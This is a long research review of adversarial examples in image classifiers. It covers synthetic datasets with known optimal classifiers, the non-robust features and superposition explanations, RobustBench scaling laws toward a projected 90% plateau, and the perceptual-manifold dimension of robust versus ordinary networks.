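Richardson and Weiss (2021), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, applied this design to realistic images. They took pairs of image classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces from CelebA (a collection of celebrity portraits), and fitted a statistical model to each class. Each model was a mixture of Gaussian distributions that vary widely in a few directions (10 for faces, 6 for digits) and very little in all the others. The researchers then sampled new training and test images from these models. Because they knew both distributions, they could compute the Bayes-optimal classifier, which assigns each image to the more probable class. They built 12 datasets of faces and 3 of digits, and the optimal classifier was close to 100% accurate on every one.

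Whether the optimal classifier is also robust depends on how spread out the classes are. Suppose each input is a single number. Class 1 is a narrow bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and class 2 is a wide one around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal classifier assigns an input to class 1 only if it is within about 0.03 of 0, and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.05 can push every class 1 input out of that band, which reduces accuracy to about 47%. Robustness is still possible, because a classifier with a wider band, reaching 0.1 on either side, would have 96% ordinary accuracy and 94% robust accuracy. The optimal classifier's vulnerability therefore proves only that the most accurate classifier is a bad choice under attack, whereas a robust optimal classifier would prove that robustness and high accuracy are compatible.

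Richardson and Weiss made two versions of their datasets. In the symmetric version, every cloud has the same small amount of noise in its narrow directions. As this noise shrinks towards zero, the optimal classifier picks the class with the nearest cloud, so an attacker has to move an image across at least half the gap between the classes. They proved this for any number of dimensions. In the asymmetric version, they added one much noisier cloud to each class, which puts almost every image near the optimal boundary.

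Robustness here is the average ℓ2 change an attack needed to alter the classifier's answer. For faces, changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible, and changes of about 3 were obvious. Fooling the optimal classifier for smiling took an average change of 3.1 in the symmetric version and 0.8 in the asymmetric one. For the classifier that told 0 from 6, the figures were 3.0 and 0.5. The data alone can therefore make the optimal classifier either robust or vulnerable.

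The main experiment used only the symmetric datasets. Richardson and Weiss trained a convolutional network, the usual type for images at the time, and two support vector machines, which try to place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples. The linear version can draw only a flat boundary. The version with a radial kernel compares each image with stored training images, which allows a curved boundary. The table gives the average change needed to fool each classifier:

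| Dataset | Optimal classifier | Convolutional network | Linear machine | Radial kernel machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy make-up | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was highly accurate but easier to fool than the optimal classifier on all 15 datasets. The difference was large for faces and smaller for digits. To fool the network, an attack had to change an image only 27% as much as it did to fool the optimal classifier on the smiling dataset, and 70% as much on the dataset of 4s and 5s.

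Making the network wider or deeper didn't help, and neither did increasing the number of training images from 200,000 to a million. The researchers also tried TRADES, a leading form of adversarial training with a setting that trades accuracy for robustness. Only one value of that setting produced a robust network, and it was much less accurate than the optimal classifier or the radial kernel machine.

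The design is strong evidence that high-dimensional images don't always make a classifier vulnerable and that robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy. The radial kernel machine learned from the same images as the network, so if it really is robust, neither a shortage of data nor intractable computation can explain the network's vulnerability.

### How robust the kernel machine really is

A better attack might fool any of these classifiers with a smaller change. That doesn't matter much for the network, since it would only make the network look more vulnerable. The result for the optimal classifier can be checked separately against distances in the data. In the symmetric male/female dataset, the average distance from an image to the nearest cloud of the other class was 6.2, and half of that, 3.1, is close to the average change that the attacks needed.

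The kernel machine has no such check, and Richardson and Weiss's figures suggest that the attack on it was weak. On the eyeglasses dataset, the machine classified every unaltered test image correctly, and the attack failed on 22% of them. The attack had no size limit, so it could always have succeeded by replacing the image with one from the other class. The failures must therefore come from its search method. The reported average of 2.39 excludes those images. An attack that fails on a fifth of the images may also make larger changes than necessary to the rest.

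The attack moved in small fixed steps along the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. The researchers repeated some tests with the Carlini–Wagner attack, a stronger, slower method they had also used on the network, and got similar distances. This is reassuring, but the Carlini–Wagner attack also follows gradients and could get stuck in the same places. A fairer test would use an attack designed for kernel machines, or a certificate that no change below a given size can succeed.

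The kernel machine was also less accurate than the network, classifying 96% of the smiling dataset and 86% of the brown-hair dataset correctly, while the network scored 99% to 100% on both. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that a robust classifier existed and the network missed it, but it gives only moderate evidence that a standard method could find one from the same images.

### Two concentric spheres

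Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on the two concentric spheres from their theorem about error rates. A simple check of a point's distance from the centre is a perfect and robust classifier, so any vulnerability must come from learning. In 500 dimensions, a standard network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million new points after training on 50 million.

They searched for errors by moving each point only along the sphere it started on, so its true label could not change. On the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. A test on 20 million random points had therefore missed errors that were close to almost every point. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors, although it could have missed some.

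The researchers then tried a "quadratic" network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the centre. For a suitable rotation z of the input, the network calculates

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer sphere" if the total exceeds 1. It is perfect if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. This makes it possible to check for adversarial examples on the spheres by reading the coefficients, without relying on an attack.

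With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients were in the correct range. With 1 million, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of the coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives the number of wrong coefficients as 325, while a figure caption gives it as 394.

Many wrong coefficients can go unnoticed because the others offset them on random inputs. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.2 and half are 0.4. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group, so its total is about 0.8 and the model classifies it correctly. The chance that a random point's total reaches the boundary at 1 is less than one in a trillion. But an attacker can rotate the point until 75% of its squared length is in the first group, which raises the total to 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1. This moves the point only about 0.26.

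The two quadratic networks had the same structure and task, so comparing them isolates the effect of the amount of data. The comparison also weakens one of Richardson and Weiss's conclusions. They found no benefit from up to a million images, but their convolutional network might have needed far more data, since a million points weren't enough for the quadratic network and 50 million were.

But on the spheres, the standard network remained vulnerable even after training on 50 million points, so a lack of data was not the only obstacle. The training objective may also matter. When a quadratic network started from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss fell, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The objective rewarded greater confidence on typical points, even when this made the network misclassify the worst-case points.

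*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another algorithm for the same task, which links any two points closer together than a threshold slightly above √2. In high dimensions, this links nearly all the points on the inner sphere to one another but leaves those on the outer sphere isolated, because outer points are usually about 1.64 from inner points and 1.84 from each other. A classifier that uses these links is robust. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points. The linking method suits this dataset unusually well, so its success on the spheres is not evidence about images in general.

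### Enlarging images without making the task harder

Shafahi and colleagues isolated the effect of image size in a similar way by enlarging MNIST digits, although nobody knows the optimal classifier for handwritten digits. Ordinary classifiers were more vulnerable on the larger digits because of their training, not the task.

In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained ordinary networks at each size. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, although very small images were also easy to attack. They classed input size as a property of the task and attributed the fall in robustness to more complicated decision boundaries.

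But copying each pixel into a block doesn't change the best achievable robustness under an ℓ∞ limit, because a classifier can average each block, and if no pixel changes by more than ε, neither does the average. Sun and colleagues enlarged their images more smoothly, so this argument holds only approximately for them, but much of the decline they saw in larger images probably still came from the networks.

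Sun and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, and their results differ from Richardson and Weiss's. Under ordinary training, robustness first fell as the training set grew, then rose to nearly 100% when they added large numbers of images from a generative model. This suggests that ordinary training can produce robust networks if there is enough data. However, the networks' gradients also shrank almost to nothing, which can make attacks fail even when a network isn't robust. The researchers argue that the gain is real, since they added no defence that would hide the gradients. In another experiment, wider networks also had smaller gradients and resisted gradient attacks, but the Carlini–Wagner attack still worked. In the data experiment, even that attack eventually became less successful, so part of the gain may be real.

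### Photographs with the "wrong" labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute vulnerability to patterns in the data. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker's small changes can remove or reverse that correlation. A faint texture slightly more common in pictures of cats could be both. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful pattern, even one that people can't see.

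To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 images so that only non-robust patterns matched the labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as cat.
2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat.
3. Label the image "cat", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

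If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new network would learn nothing useful about real cats. Its actual accuracy was far above the 10% expected from guessing:

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

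The last row is the most convincing. If every dog gets the label "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call real dogs cats and score badly. The network in the experiment could reach 43.7% only by learning from the small changes. The researchers acknowledge that a little of the accuracy in the random version may come from visible features.

They also built the opposite kind of dataset. For each training image, they started with an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network represented the two almost identically. The adjusted images should contain mainly the patterns that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on them produced a network with good accuracy and some robustness on the original test set. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier had almost no robustness.

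Both classifiers received ordinary training, so this experiment isolates the effect of the data. It shows that ordinary training doesn't always produce a highly vulnerable network. But the result still depends partly on adversarial training, which produced the network used to select which patterns to keep in the data.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that vulnerability can also arise without useful non-robust patterns. He constructed adversarial changes that fooled one network but not others. If these changes used real patterns in the data, a new network should be able to learn from them, as in the relabelling experiment. Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample and report that training on these changes didn't produce a good classifier. Nakkiran also built a dataset without such patterns, and Richardson and Weiss report that convolutional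 networks became vulnerable on it when the data were noisy.

The two sets of results are compatible. The relabelled images show that useful but fragile patterns cause some adversarial examples, and Nakkiran's counterexample shows that others can arise without them. Richardson and Weiss's results on symmetric faces support Nakkiran, because their networks were vulnerable even though the most accurate classifier didn't need fragile patterns.

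Ordinary training gave some robustness on the images that Ilyas and colleagues filtered but very little on the symmetric faces, and this difference is harder to explain. Perhaps the filtered images contained only patterns that one network had already learned to use robustly, and another network could learn those patterns easily. The experiments also used different standards. "Some robustness" on CIFAR-10 means better than an ordinary network, which scores close to zero, whereas Richardson and Weiss compared their networks with an optimal classifier.

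### Features that share dimensions

More recent experiments look for the cause inside the network. A network represents a feature, such as "has wheels", as a direction in the space of its internal values. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. The directions then can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one feature slightly changes the reading of others.

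Suppose a network must decide which of four numbers is the largest but can store only two values. It could store x₁ − x₃ and x₂ − x₄, and use them and their negatives as scores for the four classes. For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0), class 1 scores 0.6 and class 2 scores 0.5, so the network correctly chooses class 1. If an attacker raises the third number to 0.11, the score for class 1 falls to 0.49 and the network chooses class 2, even though the first number is still the largest. A network that stored all four numbers separately would be unaffected.

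Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested a larger version of this task. Each class had its own group of input values, and the correct class was the one with the largest total. They could therefore recalculate the true class after every attack, which is impossible with photographs. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, some attacks succeeded, and robust accuracy fell steadily as the researchers added classes without adding dimensions.

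The attacks also followed the predicted pattern. The researchers derived the most efficient attack from the network's weights and compared its direction with that of the changes a standard attack found. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

This design isolates the effect of network width. In the tested configurations, a linear network with too few dimensions can't compute the correct rule exactly, so no training method could remove all its errors. The vulnerability is unavoidable at that width, but contingent in that a wider network removes it.

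The same experiments suggest why one attack often fools several networks. When the inputs were unrelated, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When the inputs had a strong shared pattern of correlations, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and the rate rose to 98%.

Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers. They placed a narrow layer just before the final output and checked whether overlaps between the classes in that layer predicted how an attack would affect the other classes' scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of 2 dimensions and only 0.16 with 10. The narrowest version was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7% on unattacked images, compared with 89.3%. Overlap in this layer therefore explains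 the attacks well when the classes are forced together, but explains little when the network has enough room to separate them.

These correlations concern the shape of an attack, not how large it must be to succeed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also objects that the attack formula alone does not establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability, and notes that the measurements cover the final layer but not the features in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

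Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has dimensions, affects adversarial vulnerability and vice versa. They used small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer encouraged a network to pack in more of them, and networks with more packing were generally easier to attack, except when the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Making features rarer also changes the test data, so the first result doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of superposition, but the researchers expected this to hide the effect rather than exaggerate it.

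In ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training changes superposition, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to break internal activity down into individual features. These reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained classifiers more accurately than that of ordinary ones, which suggests less superposition. But adversarial training could simplify a network's activity in other ways too. Even if it does reduce superposition, that doesn't show that superposition made the ordinary network vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real models, which is weaker than the claim in their title.

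### From built data to photographs

A result on synthetic data can refute a universal claim, such as "every accurate classifier of high-dimensional data is vulnerable", but it can't show how much each cause of vulnerability contributes on photographs, because the researchers chose which causes to include.

The relationship between error rate and robustness found on the spheres did not hold even for simple images of digits. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks on the spheres, using three architectures and five training-set sizes. When the error rate was high enough to measure, each network's robustness was close to the maximum possible under their theorem for its error rate. This suggests that a network can become more robust only by making fewer ordinary errors. On MNIST, however, they found that a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of the images could be an average distance of 6.59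 from a typical digit. Their trained network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its errors were 1.3 away, so it could have been much more robust without becoming more accurate.

The synthetic faces are closer to photographs, but they are blurry. To measure how much this matters, Richardson and Weiss trained networks on the synthetic faces and tested them on real ones. These networks were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than networks trained on real faces, so the synthetic images keep most of the information needed for these tasks. They may still lack the fine textures that matter most for adversarial examples. The test can't show whether those textures are missing, because a network can do well on real faces without them.

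The symmetric version also assumes that photographs are symmetric, which nobody has confirmed. Richardson and Weiss set the noise to the same small value everywhere, and they accept that real images may be asymmetric. If so, the most accurate classifier of photographs could itself be vulnerable, and training other classifiers to match it more closely would not make them robust. This is a serious possibility because Ilyas and colleagues showed, using relabelled photographs, that real images contain fragile patterns that help with classification.

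Richardson and Weiss repeated the comparison on real images. On five CelebA tasks, the convolutional network was again much easier to fool than the radial kernel machine. The kernel machine was only 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the network at detecting bangs and heavy make-up, but 5 points less accurate at telling men from women. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and deer, the kernel machine was also harder to fool but about 7 points less accurate on average.

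Because of that gap, accuracy and robustness may still conflict on photographs. Low accuracy doesn't by itself make a classifier robust, since the linear machine was both the least accurate on CIFAR-10 and the easiest to fool. But a classifier can gain robustness by ignoring fragile patterns that would have made it more accurate, and the kernel machine may have done this. The researchers searched only minimally for its best settings, so a better search might close the gap. Until someone does that and attacks the machine with a stronger method, the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence that a standard classifier of photographs can be both accurate and robust.

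## Whether larger models and more data close the gap

Experiments with a known best classifier can show that a network missed a robust solution, but not how close networks come to a robust solution on photographs. The best evidence for that is how robustness scores have changed as researchers used larger networks and more training images. Each higher score rules out any claimed limit below it. Scores that stop rising are harder to interpret, because a real limit and a poor training method would both have that effect.

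### The record on CIFAR-10

For the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual starting point is a network that Madry and colleagues described in 2017. They strengthened adversarial training by altering each training image with a multi-step attack, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had used a single step. The table gives the best RobustBench entry from each year in which the record rose, with approximate parameter counts. Nearly all the leading networks are WideResNets, which are convolutional networks named for their depth and width. WideResNet-34-10, for example, has 34 layers and ten times the basic width.

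| Year | Network | Parameters | Added training images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Madry and colleagues) | 46 million | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | external images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | external images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | external images | 92.23% | 66.56% |
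| 2023 | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy on unaltered images rose along with robust accuracy. The gap between the two, which is the share of images a network classifies correctly until someone attacks them, fell from 43.1 percentage points to 20.0.

The 2024 network from Bartoldson and colleagues still has the best verified result. A modified version scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. In April 2026, RobustBench had no CIFAR-10 entry from 2025 or 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 network first. Two years without a new record could mean that progress has become difficult or that fewer researchers are training and submitting such networks.

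On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the attacker may usually change each pixel by up to 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. The best RobustBench score in mid-2024 was just under 60%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The 30 robust ImageNet models averaged 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under attack. The ten most robust averaged 77.9% on unaltered images, 13 points below the best ordinary classifier. Robust ImageNet models therefore remain further behind than the CIFAR-10 models, despite facing a weaker attack.

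### Larger networks without more data

The CIFAR-10 record rose while networks and training sets were both growing, so it can't show which mattered. The leaderboard also includes results from three research groups that each trained a smaller and a larger network with the same method and no added images. Making the network four to six times larger raised robust accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.4 points, and none of these networks scored above 58.1%. Someone who knew only these results could reasonably have suspected a ceiling of about 60%.

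Adding images removed this apparent ceiling. In 2020, one group's WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.1% when trained without extra images and 65.9% when trained with them. In 2021, the same group reached 66.1% with the same design and 100 million synthetic images. A larger network also helped more with that much data. The group's WideResNet-28-10, which has about a seventh as many parameters, scored 63.4%.

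The cleanest test of added data is an experiment from 2025 by Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine. They trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and kept the other settings fixed:

| Share of synthetic images | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
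|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

The researchers used a quicker, weaker attack than AutoAttack for this comparison, so the robust scores are slightly too high, but not by enough to explain a difference of 17 points. Training on the original images alone left the transformer much less accurate even without an attacker, which suggests it was memorising those images.

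The synthetic images came from a generative model that had learned from CIFAR-10's training photographs, so the transformer gained 17 points without any new photographs. This is strong evidence against the view that 50,000 photographs contain too little information to get much beyond 57%, though they may still contain too little to reach 90%. The result also shows why a plateau in scores is weak evidence of a ceiling, since the scores without added images had levelled off only because of how researchers were using the data.

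### How the scaling laws work

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this approach could go by training eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic datasets of 5 million to 100 million images. The images came from seven versions of the image generators and varied in quality. The team measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when those statistics match.

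They then fitted a formula for the network's loss on attacked test images, where a lower loss is better:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on image quality, with E proportional to (1 + FID)^ϵ, where ϵ is another fitted constant.

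The fit had three stages:

1. They estimated A, B, E, α and β from 40 training runs on images from their best generator, which had an FID of 1.65.
2. They held these values fixed and estimated the effect of quality from runs on three worse datasets.
3. They checked the formula against two datasets that they had not used in the fit, with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26, and found that it predicted the losses accurately.

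With perfect synthetic images, the fitted value of E was 0.48. A more complicated formula, in which poor images could limit the benefit of more data, gave 0.52. When the researchers converted losses into accuracies, the first formula implied that robust accuracy would level off near 90%.

The formula can also be used to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model, partly because every training step includes a ten-step attack. It is best to increase network size and dataset size at nearly the same rate, so with 100 times as much computation, the network should be about 9 times larger and the dataset about 11 times larger.

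By this standard, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with as much computation as an earlier WideResNet-70-16, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, against 70.69% for the larger one. This supports the formula for short extrapolations and shows that researchers could still gain robustness by using the same amount of computation better.

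### From 74% to 90%

Matching the human performance in the study by using much more computation looks hopeless. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for their record network, which took a little over 10^21 operations. It is also about 25 million times the computation used to train an early Llama model with 7 billion parameters, as estimated by the usual rule for language models.

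These figures depend on extending the curve a very long way. By the cost formula, the runs on which the researchers based their fit ranged from about 2 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^20 operations, a factor of roughly 1,000. Over a range like that, a curve that levels off can look the same as one that doesn't. Suppose the error rate (in per cent) is either 10 + 30 × C^−0.1 or 40 × C^−0.07, where C is computation relative to the smallest run:

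| Computation C | Error if it levels off at 10% | Error if it keeps falling towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| 10^12 | 11.9% | 5.8% |

No realistic experiment on the first four rows could show which curve was correct, even though one implies a limit of 90% and the other implies none. The real fit is somewhat better than this example because it varies network size and dataset size separately. But both formulas for the effect of quality include a constant term for the remaining loss, so the fact that both predict a plateau is weak evidence that one exists.

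Even if the plateau is real, the estimate covers only WideResNets trained with one kind of adversarial training. Another architecture could have a lower value of E. The estimate is good evidence that scaling up the 2024 method will not solve the problem at an affordable cost, but much weaker evidence that no classifier can exceed 90%.

### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues also looked for an independent reason to expect a limit. Their record network failed under AutoAttack on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, classified the attacked versions of those images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals, and their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

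On average, the people were right about roughly 64% of the attacked images that the network got wrong. If they were also right about all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31% under the same assumption. The human figure is close to the predicted plateau, and the researchers conclude that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels.

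They also made a stricter count, in which an attacked image was valid if two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most participants made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

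This is good evidence that a budget of 8/255 can change what a person sees in a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, but weak evidence about the exact size of the limit. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and the 90.46% figure depends on the assumption that they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so, as the researchers point out, the figure doesn't show how well people would do against an attack aimed at them.

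The images people saw also depended on which network the attack targeted. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which attacks on a robust network fooled people more easily than attacks on an ordinary one. Attacks on a different classifier with the same robust accuracy could therefore produce a different number of invalid images, so 90% isn't a fixed property of CIFAR-10.

Human error does not set a limit for every classifier either. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a horse until people call it a deer. A classifier that still answers "horse" is correct under the original-label definition, which RobustBench uses. The measured distances between CIFAR-10 classes also allow a classifier to score above 90%, although it would sometimes have to disagree with people about what a picture shows.

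### What it would mean to close the gap

The size of the remaining gap depends on the target. For the 2024 record network, the main options are:

| Target | Target score | Network's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacked image correct | 100% | 73.71% | 26.3 |
| Best ordinary classifier's accuracy on unaltered images | 99.50% | 73.71% | 25.8 |
| The network's own accuracy on unaltered images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 |
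| Average person, all attacked images | 90.46% | 73.71% | 16.8 |
| Average person, valid attacked images only | 96.46% | 79.49% | 17.0 |

A target of 100% accuracy is a poor test of whether vulnerability is inherent. Under that target, ordinary mistakes count as failures of robustness, and the classifier must recover the original label even when the attacker has erased the object. Human performance is a better target because an adversarial example is, by definition, one that a person would classify correctly. Removing the invalid images raises the network's and people's scores by about six points each but barely changes the gap between them. Those images therefore explain why 100% may be out of reach, but not why the network does so much worse than people.

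To measure the harm an attacker can do, the best target for accuracy under attack is the network's own accuracy on unaltered images. But a bad classifier can meet this target, since a network that always answers "cat" is right on about 10% of CIFAR-10 images with or without an attack. The target is therefore useful only alongside a minimum accuracy on unaltered images.

Bunzel measures how much less accurate robust models are than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models he compares average 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier, and the ten most robust average 5.9 points below it. Some of that difference comes from architecture. When he compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average difference is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

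The loss of accuracy on unaltered images is much smaller at the top of the leaderboard. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack. The record network is only 1.1 points less accurate on unaltered images. The comparison favors the robust network, which is about ten times larger and was trained on 300 million extra images. It still refutes the claim that a network must be several points less accurate than an ordinary WideResNet to reach 70% robust accuracy.

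Wu and colleagues found another sign that accuracy and robustness conflict less than they once seemed to. They raised a TRADES setting from 3 to 6, which normally makes a model more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Their transformer's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, but its robust accuracy also fell, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

### The forecast against later results

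Wu and colleagues also report a higher score than the verified record of 73.71%. Their original transformer reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack. A larger version reached 72.17%, and training the original for three times as long gave 72.52%. A larger version trained for five times as long reached 74.97%, with 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images. The 74.97% result is not on the RobustBench leaderboard, so it has had less outside scrutiny than the record.

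This score is compatible with the forecast of a plateau at 90%, as any score below 90% would be. It is more useful for checking the curve that leads to the plateau. If we count an epoch (one pass through the data) as 50,000 images, as Bartoldson and colleagues do, the transformer processed about 500 million images during training, the same number as the record WideResNet. It did slightly better with a different architecture and only 50 million distinct synthetic images. A curve fitted to WideResNets may therefore underestimate how well other networks can do, although a difference of 1.3 points between two separately trained models is too small to establish this.

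A better test would repeat the whole set of training runs with transformers. If E were much lower, the plateau would be a property of WideResNets. If several very different architectures and training methods all gave a limit near 90%, a common cause in the data or the threat model would be more likely. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest repeating their measurements with other datasets and architectures.

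### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Scaling laws describe how robustness changes with size, but not what a robust network does differently. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that ordinary networks assign far too many images to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. For "cat", this set includes photographs of cats, but also a huge number of images that look like static.

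To sample this set, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step until the network is more than 90% confident. They then estimate the set's dimension in two ways. The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the main directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 10. If they vary in only two directions and one has nine times the variance of the other, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2.

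The other estimate uses the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest along a line, but only about 3.5% further in 20 dimensions. This method underestimates the dimension when there are few samples, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

The images that an ordinary WideResNet classifies as a single class had a participation ratio, a measure of dimension, of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class, the figure was about 10. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a high-dimensional set fills most of the space of images, so any picture of a dog lies close to something the network accepts as a cat. They compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions. The most robust had participation ratios of about 250. In one network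 with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for the classes with the lowest dimensions, such as deer (80) and dog (133), were recognisable as animals. Less robust networks mostly produced static. The researchers found the same relationship between robustness and dimension among ImageNet models.

The correlation is clear, but part of it may come from the 90% threshold. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident about correctly classified photographs, while robust ones are usually only 60% to 70% confident. The threshold therefore selects typical images for an ordinary network and extreme ones for a robust network, which could make the robust network's set look smaller. A fairer comparison would set the threshold relative to each network's usual confidence. The study also did not change the dimension directly, so adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without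 either one causing the other.

The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The participation ratio of 10 describes CIFAR-10 photographs, but people also recognise cats in noisy photographs, drawings and pictures with strange colours. The set of images that people would call cats must therefore have a higher dimension than the photographs, though probably a far lower one than an ordinary network's set, since people don't see cats in static.

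Salvatore and colleagues go beyond the correlation and claim that a network cannot become robust unless the dimension of its perceptual manifolds falls to near the human level. A network with very high robust accuracy and a dimension in the thousands would refute this, but a vulnerable network with a low dimension would not, because they claim only that a low dimension is necessary.

In principle, someone could build the refuting network by adding a rule to any highly robust classifier. The rule applies to images in which neighbouring pixels differ by more than 0.3 on average, as they do in random static, and assigns each image to one of the ten classes at random with 99% confidence. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the average difference by at most about 0.06, so ordinary photographs, which are much smoother, never trigger the rule. Robust accuracy stays the same, but every class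 now includes an enormous amount of static, and each class's participation ratio rises to nearly 3,072.

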